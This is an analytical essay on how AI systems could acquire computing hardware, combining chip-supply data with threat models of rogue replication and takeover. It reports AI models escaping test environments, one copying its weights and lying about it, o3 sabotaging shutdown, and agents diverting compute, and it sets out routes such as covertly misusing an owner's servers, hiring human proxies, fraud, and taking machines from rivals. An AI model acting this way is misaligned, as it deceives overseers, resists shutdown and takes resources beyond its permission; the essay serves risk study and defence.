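These cases came to light because something went wrong, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI makes the same point about its own incident reports. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three incidents in which a model had got out of its test environment, then found a fourth that the search had missed. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). No court has yet tested that allegation. Neither Anthropic's count nor California's is limited to attempts to get resources.

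Controlled tests can measure how often a model does something, but many measure whether it can do it when told to. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, 20 families of tasks that test the skills an AI would need to copy itself and keep the copies running, including getting money and computing power. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the families, or on nine when the researchers used only the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers but had trouble with identity checks, and the researchers concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating on its own. Today's models are much more capable, so that conclusion is no longer a reason to think AI lacks the ability.

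*OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* (Harvey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex took the funds from vulnerable smart contracts 72% of the time. Taking the funds was the assigned task, so the result doesn't show that the model would do this if someone asked it to fix a website.

Other tests come closer to measuring what models are inclined to do. Fortune (2026) describes experiments in which Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, strongly instructed several models to pursue a goal. Claude 3 Opus once copied what it took to be its own weights (the internal numbers that make up the model) to another server, then lied about it. Even if the copying had been real, the model would still have needed hardware to run the copy. Because the models were strongly instructed, the experiments are also weak evidence of what models do in ordinary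 work.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) tested whether models would let someone switch them off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. With 100 runs, the true rate in that setting could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. Turner's theorems concern this kind of behaviour, though staying switched on is not the same as acquiring new resources.

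A test of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model tried to take extra compute once in every 1,000 tasks, 100 runs would include no attempts about 90% of the time. A company that ran 30,000 agents on one task each would still see about 30 attempts.

A more direct experiment would give an agent a long task, limited compute, and a way to get more. Researchers would vary whether the extra compute would help and whether the instructions forbade taking it or didn't mention it. They could also vary how much compute was available and how much the task needed, and record whether the agent stopped when it had enough.

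## How much hardware exists and how an AI could gain use of it

The agents in these incidents gained access to a few accounts, some paid computing and someone else's cloud sandbox. The world has far more hardware than that, and a handful of companies own most of it.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia GPU, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that developers often use for training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips by comparing their peak rates in an 8-bit format. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

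Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running, because new chips take time to install. About 16 million were in use if installation took three months, or about 12 million if it took six.

Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the total computing capacity of all AI chips sold rose 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the 20 million would have become about 32 million by the middle of 2026. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

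Capacity for running AI agents grew faster than this, increasing 4.6-fold in the same year. An agent that has worked on a task for hours must keep a long record in memory, so the number of agents a chip can run depends on its memory and its connections to other chips as well as its arithmetic speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade-press article, reports that the estimate assumes each agent has a record of 262,000 tokens (pieces of words) and adds about 1,000 with each request. By this measure, one Nvidia GB300 chip equals eight H200s, an improved version of the H100. When Epoch AI checked the measure against a real model, the GB300 produced only about half the predicted output.

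Old chips totaling twenty million H100-equivalents would support far fewer long-running agents than new chips with the same total, so an AI that wanted to run many copies of itself would care whether its chips were old or new.

### Who owns it and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

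The companies that build the most capable models mostly rent their hardware. OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had more than a million, and xAI had 600,000 to 700,000. Even including the AI labs inside Google and Meta, these developers probably used less than half the world's capacity. Much of the rest runs other companies' models or the systems that select which advertisements and videos people see.

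An AI can quickly gain the use of hardware that its developer doesn't own. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic's models the use of a competitor's chips without anyone having to move them.

Epoch AI also tracks individual sites, mainly from satellite images and building permits. These were the largest in November 2026:

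| Site | Chip owner | Power for computing hardware | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The figures are approximate and go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On a single day in October, it raised its figure for one Anthropic site, Lake Mariner, from 59,000 to 293,000 H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*). The record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

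The 99 sites on the list have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing hardware, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. New York City's peak demand is 11 gigawatts. Nobody, including an AI trying to gain hardware without permission, could run a site like Colossus 2 in secret, because such a site needs its own substations and is visible in satellite photographs.

### What limits new capacity

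A single company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips. Each chip combines processors, stacks of fast memory and advanced packaging that joins them, so a shortage of any one limits how many chips can be made. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest chip designers used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. Factories could switch some processor production from phones to AI, but hardly any memory or packaging was left for the extra chips. Packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*.

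Epoch AI expects the largest site by 2028 to be Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 megawatts of power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that if past trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts, about four times as much power as the Wisconsin site.

Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, and expected to spend $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI puts worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. For the whole industry's computing power to grow that fast, spending would have to more than double every year, even with better chips. Starting from $1 trillion in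 2027, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Buyers already want more computing power than the industry can supply. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. An AI seeking chips today would find few idle ones, so it would have to outbid other buyers or take chips from someone already using them.

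### Hardware overhang

An AI could spread to a great deal of existing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses that term for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AIs already exists when someone develops the software. There could then be many such AIs as soon as there is one. If the software instead arrives while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AIs would be rare.

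Training creates an overhang of its own, because it takes much more compute than running one copy of the finished model. If a training run uses D FLOP over T seconds, and each copy needs c FLOP/s, the same hardware can afterwards run

copies = D / (T × c)

The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If it took 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the hardware averaged 5.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. That is enough to run about 58,000 copies of a model at once if each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s.

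The number of copies depends heavily on the assumed length of the run and the assumed needs of each copy. If the run took 200 days, the hardware would support only 29,000 copies. If each copy needed 10^14 FLOP/s, it would support 580,000, and better software could reduce each copy's needs by that much in two years at the rate Tadepalli estimated. But chips often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory when they run a model, so they might support fewer copies than their arithmetic speed suggests. Running the copies would also take up chips that the owner would normally use to train its next model.

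Yudkowsky and Soares guess, in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They use this figure to argue that if AIs became able to take over with a million instances, little time would pass before a million were running. They also warn against treating one instance as one person, which applies to all of these calculations.

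The world's hardware could run many more copies of an AI than one training cluster could. An H100 working at 40% of its peak delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a copy that needs 10^15 FLOP/s would occupy 2.5 H100s. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could then run eight million copies, if nobody used them for anything else.

### Karnofsky's version

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, the writer Holden Karnofsky uses a much larger example to argue that AIs would not need to be smarter than people to overpower them. He supposes that around 2036 a company trains an AI that can do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training takes 10^30 FLOP, and running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. The compute used for training could therefore run the AI for

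10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years. Spread over many copies, that is 300 million copies for a year each, equivalent to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thinks the AIs could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently, which might take their number into the billions.

Measured in copy-years, his result is about 20,000 times larger than the Grok 4 example's, because his training run is 2,000 times larger and his copies need a tenth as much compute. Finishing a run of 10^30 FLOP in a year would take about 80 million H100s at 40% of their peak rate, four times as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will pass 80 million in 2027, though a single company would need much longer to gather that many. His example is therefore possible by his date of 2036 but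 far beyond what any company could do now.

The result also depends on training an AI taking much more compute than running it. If an AI needed as much compute to think through a hard problem as its developers had used to train it, the training hardware could run only one copy at a time. Recent models use more compute for reasoning than earlier ones did, which reduces the number of copies that the same hardware could run on difficult work.

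### Racing ahead to avoid an overhang

Some people worried about AI risk have argued that developers should advance AI as fast as possible to prevent a hardware overhang, in which there is enough spare computing hardware for a single breakthrough to suddenly release thousands of highly capable AIs. They reason that if the most capable AIs always needed nearly all the world's hardware, AI would improve gradually and people would have time to adapt. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for moving quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe and reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

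The argument is strongest if companies would keep buying chips at the same pace regardless of progress in AI software. The stock of chips would then grow almost sevenfold during a two-year pause in software development, and whoever trained the next model would have far more hardware to run it on.

But companies buy AI chips largely because AI keeps improving. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, after ChatGPT showed what the models could do. Faster software progress therefore seems to lead to more hardware, and a long pause might lead companies to cancel orders. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Altman later built far more computing hardware, and they think this shows that his argument was an excuse.

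They also object that an AI that needed a large share of the world's hardware might discover better algorithms, after which the same hardware could run a thousand AIs, each faster than the original. They think algorithms could improve a great deal, because a person uses so little energy compared with a data centre. They also think intelligence may have thresholds, as when human abilities pulled far ahead of those of chimpanzees in a short time by evolutionary standards. And if training takes the most compute, finishing it frees the hardware to run many copies of the AI, even if developers reached that level of ability gradually.

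The point about training is the hardest to answer because it doesn't depend on assumptions about thresholds or future discoveries. Developers who use all their chips to train a model will have all of them available when it is finished. Racing can limit how much hardware sits idle beforehand, but it doesn't prevent the training chips from becoming available. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker because it is a single case and natural selection works very differently from AI research.

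Yudkowsky and Soares reject the race mainly because nobody knows how to make AIs reliably care about what their designers want. Developing more capable AIs sooner would not solve that problem. Someone who thinks researchers learn most from working with capable models might disagree, but that argument for speed has little to do with hardware.

### When the owner allots it

An AI could get hardware from its owner, pay for it, or take it without permission. Its owner could provide by far the most. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could have run 680,000 copies of an AI that needs 2.5 H100-equivalents per copy. The AI might not have to seek this hardware at all, since the company makes money by running its models.

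An AI that wanted more computing power could argue for it. For example, an AI that helps plan a company's research might recommend doubling the compute for its own experiments. Managers may find it hard to tell whether the AI wants the compute or the experiments are worth it, and both could be true. They could have a different model review the request or run a smaller test first, but they might approve it simply because the AI's earlier advice was good.

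An AI could also misuse hardware it already had. Cold Takes describes AIs that appear to be working on a company's projects while they use its servers for their own purposes. If an AI diverted 1% of OpenAI's fleet in this way, it would have 17,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 6,800 copies of itself.

The owner is well placed to notice, because it can compare the work it receives with the computing it paid for, watch network traffic and inspect what each program is doing. A firewall alert revealed ROME's mining. But a large AI company runs a huge number of experiments, many of which fail for ordinary reasons, so the loss of 1% of its computing could go unnoticed for some time. If AIs also did the monitoring, the owner would have to trust them not to help each other.

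Once the hardware's owner knows what the AI is doing, it can stop the AI by switching off the machines or giving them other work. This is the main weakness of an AI with hundreds of thousands of copies on one company's hardware. Karnofsky therefore expects that AIs planning to overpower people would want a "headquarters" somewhere else, safe from shutdown, before doing anything that would reveal their plans.

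### When the AI pays for it

An AI with money could rent servers from a cloud company or buy chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That works out to a little under $2 per H100-equivalent per hour. At $2 an hour, a copy of the AI that occupies 2.5 H100-equivalents would cost $5 an hour to run, or about $44,000 a year.

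A population of AIs can grow in this way as long as each copy earns more than it costs. If a copy costs $44,000 a year to run, one that earns $88,000 can pay for itself and one more, but the population shrinks if each copy earns only $40,000. Many people who work at a computer earn more than $44,000. An AI that could do their jobs might earn less than they do, because companies could run similar AIs to do the same work, and the competition would push down what anyone paid for it. An AI without a legal identity would also have trouble signing contracts and collecting its wages.

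METR examined this possibility in a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. It found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to thousands or millions of human equivalents. METR estimated that the agents could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year by capturing 5% of the market in one kind of email fraud. At the prices above, $200 million would rent about 11,400 H100-equivalents for a year, enough to run 4,600 copies.

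These figures are a better guide to how much hardware the money could buy than to whether an AI could keep earning it. Banks and police already pursue fraud, and would have more reason to if an AI were responsible. A larger population of AIs would commit more fraud, move more money and leave more traces.

Small amounts of hardware may also be useless to a large model. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so an AI whose weights fill five terabytes would need at least eight such servers to run efficiently. It would have to find those first 64 GPUs without help from copies of itself, though it could then run many copies on them together. A smaller model would be much easier to move but probably less capable.

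Companies that sell or rent hardware can detect an AI customer. Cloud companies can ask for identification, check where payments come from and look at how customers use their machines. Models in the RepliBench tests had trouble with these checks. But some providers ask for very little information, and Karnofsky notes that an AI might persuade a person to rent servers on its behalf. The provider would then see an ordinary customer, because that person would have a passport and a bank account.

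An AI that rented hardware through many people and providers could survive the loss of any one of them. It would still struggle to get a large block of hardware in one place, because the biggest customers have signed contracts years ahead. This would limit its ability to train a successor, since training a large model requires fast connections between chips. Copies of the AI that work on separate problems can use slower connections.

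### When the AI takes it

An AI might also run on machines without their owners' consent. About 29% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents, belonged to organisations other than the five largest owners. If an AI gained the use of 1% of that, it would have 58,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 23,000 copies of itself. Nobody knows whether 1% is realistic, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident got only a tiny fraction of that amount.

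Because chips are scarce, owners have good reason to notice when someone uses theirs without permission. A company that rents out 1,000 GPUs loses a tenth of its income while an unknown program occupies 100 of them. An AI could take less from each owner to be harder to notice, but it would then need hardware from many more owners, any of whom might discover and report it. It could also lose its machines without anyone suspecting an AI, because technicians routinely wipe and reinstall servers that behave oddly.

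A physical takeover of a data centre would yield much more. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per copy, Colossus 2 could run 590,000 copies. But the AI would need 1,246 megawatts of electricity for the chips alone, as well as cooling, spare parts and people or robots to install them. The electricity company could cut the power. In their essay on AI civilizations, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence could rely on human infrastructure, including existing robots and laboratories, until it had built its own. That assumes the people who run the infrastructure either don't realise what is happening or can't stop it. An AI with abilities similar to a person's would struggle to hide the takeover from them or prevent them from stopping it.

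| Route | Example | H100-equivalents | Copies | What could expose it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner allots it | OpenAI's whole fleet, end of 2025 | 1,700,000 | 680,000 | Nothing to expose | The owner or its cloud suppliers |
| AI misuses its allotment | 1% of that fleet | 17,000 | 6,800 | Missing output, network alerts | The owner |
| AI pays | $200 million a year | 11,400 | 4,600 | Identity checks, payments | Providers, banks, police |
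| AI takes it | 1% of capacity outside the five largest owners | 58,000 | 23,000 | Busy machines, lost income | Each machine's owner |

The figures in the last three examples are illustrative, and any of them could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. Even so, none of the unauthorised routes provides nearly as much computing power as a leading developer can give its own AI.

### Whether lawful users would dwarf it

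The main objection to the idea that rogue AIs could gather a decisive amount of hardware is that lawful developers would add it much faster. If OpenAI's computing power grows fourfold in 2026, as it did in 2025, the company will add an average of 14,000 H100-equivalents a day. A rogue population that collected 100,000 in a year would have gained about as much as OpenAI adds in a week. Lawful developers would also have newer models, because they can train them openly in large data centres, and they could use those models to look for the rogue ones.

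In *AI 2027*'s rogue replication scenario, the population of rogue AIs grows from nothing in mid-2026 to about 100,000 copies by November and a million in early 2027. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per copy, 100,000 copies would need 250,000 H100-equivalents and a million would need 2.5 million, which is more than OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025. The scenario is speculative, and the incidents that companies reported in 2026 were far smaller.

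People who take rogue replication seriously can accept most of this objection. They make the more modest claim that a population of AIs about as capable as people would be hard to eliminate completely, even if it never controlled 5% of the world's chips. Police have found it difficult to eliminate criminal hacking groups, which also work in small, separate units and move when someone finds them. A few thousand copies could do serious damage through cyberattacks without competing with OpenAI.

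The objection also depends on lawful developers continuing to grow and keeping their AIs under control. If governments halted AI development because of an accident, rogue systems might continue developing while lawful developers stopped, but they would still have to find hardware while people were looking for them. If a leading developer's AIs turned against it, they would already have the largest hardware fleet, at least until someone switched it off. An AI seeking a great deal of compute would therefore usually do better to stay on its owner's hardware and keep the owner's trust.

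### What owners, cloud companies and states can withhold

An AI developer can decide not to run a model or not to train the next one. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August 2026. The hold delayed one way of using the company's chips to make a more capable AI, but the company could still use them for other work. A hold of this kind therefore protects people only if the developer also controls what runs on the chips in the meantime.

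Cloud companies could enforce such a decision from outside. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Those companies can limit or cut off a customer's use, though they would lose a lot of income if they did this to one of their biggest customers.

Cloud providers can check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large AI models. These checks work best against an AI with no human helpers, because they establish that a real person opened the account but not who decides what to run on it. Providers would learn more by watching for unusual use, such as hundreds of new accounts all running the same model, but customers with legitimate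 secrets may object.

States can restrict the chips themselves. The United States has limited sales of its best AI chips to China, and China's small share of the world's capacity suggests that the limits have had some effect. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. That is about 3% of the world's stock, or as much as xAI had at the time. This shows that large numbers of chips can reach buyers whom a powerful government is trying to exclude, though smuggling on this scale took many people and a lot of money, so it doesn't show that a rogue AI could do the same.

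Governments also sometimes loosen the limits. IFP, an American think tank, reports that Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China with manufacturing capacity that could have gone to newer chips. IFP argues that while supply is this tight, each H200 exported to China reduces the United States' computing power by more than it increases China's. The same reasoning applies to an AI's owner, because a company that wants more chips for its models has to get them from the same few factories as everyone else.

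Restrictions on buying new chips take effect fairly quickly because the world's stock of chips is growing fast. If the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips sold during that year make up 62% of the total. If a government stopped an organisation from buying new chips, the organisation's share of the world's capacity would be much smaller within a year. But its old chips would keep working for several years, and better software would let each of them do more.

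Export controls also depend on where the chips are and who buys them, but an AI can use a computer in another country. An AI running on an American company's servers in Texas faces no export controls. Only the company and its cloud supplier could restrict it, and a company that imposes restrictions alone may worry that a competitor will get ahead in the meantime.

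## How a lead in hardware grows or shrinks among rivals

A lead in hardware lasts only if having more hardware makes it easier to get still more, or if early buyers can keep later ones out. A company that worries about a competitor getting ahead usually assumes that the lead will last.

### Bidding for a fixed supply

Suppose two rival systems, meaning AIs with different goals or owners that could use the same hardware, bid for a fixed amount of compute. Both pay the same price per unit, which rises until their combined demand equals the supply. One has ten times as much at stake, so its best possible outcome is worth 10V and the other's is worth V.

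If both rivals resemble the predictor, whose returns follow a power law, the one with ten times as much at stake wants about 9 times as much compute at any given price (10^(1/1.05) ≈ 9.0). The two therefore split the supply about 90 to 10, however large it is.

If both rivals resemble the prover, for which the value of C units of computing power levels off as V(1 − e^(−C)), the one with ten times as much at stake wants only ln 10, or about 2.3, more units than the other. With a supply of 25 units, it gets 13.65 and the other gets 11.35, a split of about 55 to 45.

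| Rivals' goals | Units available | Split |
|---|---|---|
| Both like the predictor | Any number | 90 to 10 |
| Both like the prover | 5 | 73 to 27 |
| Both like the prover | 25 | 55 to 45 |
| Both like the prover | 250 | 50.5 to 49.5 |

Two provers end up nearly equal when hardware is plentiful, because each soon has almost everything it wants. When there are 2.3 units of hardware or fewer, the prover with more at stake buys them all.

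The split is most uneven when the AIs have different kinds of goals. Suppose the prover has 10V at stake, the predictor has only V, and about 30,000 units are for sale. The prover buys 16 units, which get it more than 99.9999% of what it wants, and the predictor buys the rest. One AI could therefore hold nearly all the hardware while its rival still gets almost everything it wants.

These examples assume that each rival can pay whatever the compute is worth to it. A system with a great deal at stake but no money would get no compute. Over time, a system's ability to pay may depend on how much compute it already has.

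### When compute brings in more compute

A system can use its compute to earn money for more, or to find ways of getting more. Suppose that in each period a system with C units adds

0.5 × C^b

The exponent b measures how strongly a system's current hardware affects how much more it can add. A system with twice the compute of another adds twice as much if b is 1, less than that if b is below 1, and more if b is above 1.

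A leader with 2 units and a trailing system with 1 unit then grow as follows:

| b | Leader's multiple after one period | After five periods | Units after five periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 6.7 against 4.6 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 15.2 against 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 190 against 22 |

When b is 0.5, the trailing system catches up in relative terms, although the absolute gap grows from 1 unit to 2.1. When b is 1.5, the leader pulls further ahead and would soon need more hardware than the world's factories can supply.

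Ordinary factors could put b below or above 1. A system that gives its best-paid work to its first chips will earn less from later ones, and a very large buyer pushes up the price it pays, both of which lower b. Fixed hardware needs raise it. If training a model takes 1 unit of hardware whatever the system's size, a system with 2 units has 1 left to earn money with, while a system with 10 has 9. The larger system then earns nine times the income with five times the hardware.

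#### What the companies' growth suggests

Nobody has measured b for an AI acting on its own behalf. The nearest evidence comes from AI companies, which use hardware to earn revenue and attract investment, then spend the money on more hardware.

OpenAI's growth suggests a b near 1. Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, reports that the company's computing capacity rose 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, while its annualised revenue rose tenfold, from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. OpenAI started 2024 with 0.2 gigawatts and added 0.4 that year, then started 2025 with 0.6 and added 1.3. It added 3.25 times as much in 2025 from three times the starting capacity, which implies a b of about 1.1.

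Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, believes more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. She has a reason to say so, because the company is asking investors to pay for more. The figures would also look much the same if demand for AI had driven both revenue and hardware purchases. And data on one company's growth over time mix the effect of its size with that of a booming market, so 1.1 is probably too high.

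Comparing two companies over the same year removes some of the market's effect. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI had about 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had about 209,000. A year later, they had 1.74 million and 1.19 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI went from having 1.8 times Anthropic's capacity to having 1.5 times, which implies a b of about 0.5.

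That number depends heavily on the data used. Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's 2024 capacity from its cloud spending, which gave 506,000 and would lower b to about 0.3. Anthropic's cloud bills were $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, while OpenAI's were $6.8 billion and $16.3 billion. If this spending is a fair stand-in for capacity, b was higher, at about 0.8.

Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is uncertain too, because the estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI described Anthropic in the memo as short of compute and argued that OpenAI's infrastructure gave it a structural lead. OpenAI had an interest in making its rival look small. If Anthropic had more capacity than estimated, the lead shrank faster and b was lower.

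All three comparisons give a b below 1, but they cover the same two companies in one year. Anthropic may have caught up because customers liked its products, a reason that has little to do with how much hardware it started with. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and it used the resulting income and funding to sign new hardware deals. Investors would not fund a rogue AI on the strength of rapid growth from a small base.

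Epoch AI found that the five largest owners of hardware have increased their share of the world's capacity, which suggests a b slightly above 1 for that group. So the evidence is mixed, and it fits neither leads that disappear quickly nor one owner pulling far ahead of the rest.

#### If AI does the research

The value of b could rise if AIs took over the work of improving AI. A leader could then use its larger stock of chips to develop better software, earn more from each chip, and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loops they describe are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration in AI capability. That result doesn't give b directly, but a stronger loop would still help a leader whose better software brought in more money for hardware.

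An AI could get better at AI research tests without getting better at other valuable work. Such an AI might improve its own software quickly but earn no more than before, so it would still have to persuade somebody to pay for its hardware.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes a similar argument about national economies. Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, as the two systems do when b is 1. If AI made growth speed up, the leading country could pull further ahead until it produced more than 99% of the world's output. The essay concludes that the leader could do this only if it tried hard to, and sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it. Likewise, a leading AI system might never pull away if its owner spent the gains on other things or sold its best software to rivals.

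A leader also can't increase its share of compute indefinitely. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can't grow much faster than the factories' output, and each company can gain share mainly by taking it from the other.

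### First movers and late starters

Even if having hardware didn't help an AI get more of it, the AI might hurry to get hardware before a rival did. Omohundro argues that acting early to get resources gives a "first mover advantage in preventing others from using them". Most resources are in space, and he expects this advantage to make systems try to be the first to explore any region of it.

A rival can lead an AI to buy hardware before it needs it. Suppose a block of chips costs 1 today and is worth 3 to an AI that will have no use for it until next year. AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate the same computing power will cost about 0.77 next year. With no rival, the AI should wait and gain 2.23 instead of 2. But it should buy now if there is more than about a 10% chance that a rival will take the block in the meantime and leave nothing to replace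 it. A rival that reasons the same way will also buy early, and both may pay for chips that sit idle.

According to Bostrom, if competing agents have already secured all the resources within reach in space, a late starter may have nothing left to colonise and so no reason to spend anything on expansion. Competition can therefore discourage late agents from expanding, even though it can make early ones hurry. Bostrom adds that when a superintelligence is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, its incentives become complicated in ways that people don't yet fully understand.

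He also considers an agent that could become the first superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If its goals were fairly unbounded, it would value improving its own mind very highly. A slight lead over a rival could then be worth far more than the extra computing alone, just as winning a patent race by a day can be worth more than a day's work.

Bostrom's example is a poor match for chips because it involves a fixed supply of galaxies, while factories make more chips every month. If the supply of AI chips keeps growing at its recent rate, a system that held all of them today and got no more would have only 15% of the total after two years. A late starter could bid for the new chips.

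An early mover could keep its lead longer by controlling what chips depend on, such as memory production, packaging or connections to the power grid. Long-term contracts can also shut out newcomers for a while, but they expire, and the holder may rent out the hardware, as xAI did with Colossus 1.

### Systems that spread fastest

The same worry arises even if most AIs don't want compute. If some systems spread faster than others, they will eventually run on most of the hardware, however rare they were at first. Most running AIs would then be good at acquiring hardware, although hardly any of the original ones were.

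Suppose there are 100 systems, each needing the same amount of hardware. At first, 1% are of a type that doubles in number every month, and the rest double every three months.

| Month | Fast spreaders | Others | Fast spreaders' share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 100 |
| 5 | 32 | 314 | 9% | 346 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 998 | 51% | 2,022 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3,168 | 91% | 35,936 |

The groups are equal after about ten months, and five months later the fast spreaders hold more than 90% of the hardware. The total column shows the whole population growing 20-fold in ten months and 359-fold in fifteen, while the world's stock of chips would grow only about 2.2-fold and 3.3-fold. The whole population could keep growing this way for fifteen months only if it started with less than 1% of the world's hardware and the rest were available to it.

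Removal matters just as much. If owners find and delete a quarter of the fast spreaders each month but leave the slower ones alone, parity takes 26 months instead of ten. If they delete 37%, the fast spreaders never rise above 1% of the population, and if they delete half, their number stops growing. Fast spreaders are also more likely to attract attention, because they keep appearing on new machines.

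The argument holds only if copies inherit whatever makes a system spread. Copies of a model do, because they are identical to the original. But identical copies also share weaknesses. If thousands of them get into servers through the same flaw, one software update can close that route to all of them. The argument also depends on the copies continuing to spread after they have taken the machines that are easiest to get into.

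A more aggressive system can grow even when there is no spare hardware, by taking machines from its rivals. When every machine is busy, it will outgrow a system that leaves its rivals alone. Each machine it takes leaves a rival with fewer resources to defend itself and gives the attacker more. Such a system might need only a narrow set of skills, such as finding exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured cloud accounts and tricking staff. A small model that was mediocre at everything else could in principle spread further than a far more capable one.

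This version is hard to dismiss, since computer worms have spread in much the same way. Its weakest assumption is that the displaced AI must defend the machine itself. The owner can wipe the machine and restore it from a backup, and a large cloud company still has its security team after an intruder takes over a few thousand servers. These defenses would be weaker if the displaced AIs had been running the security.

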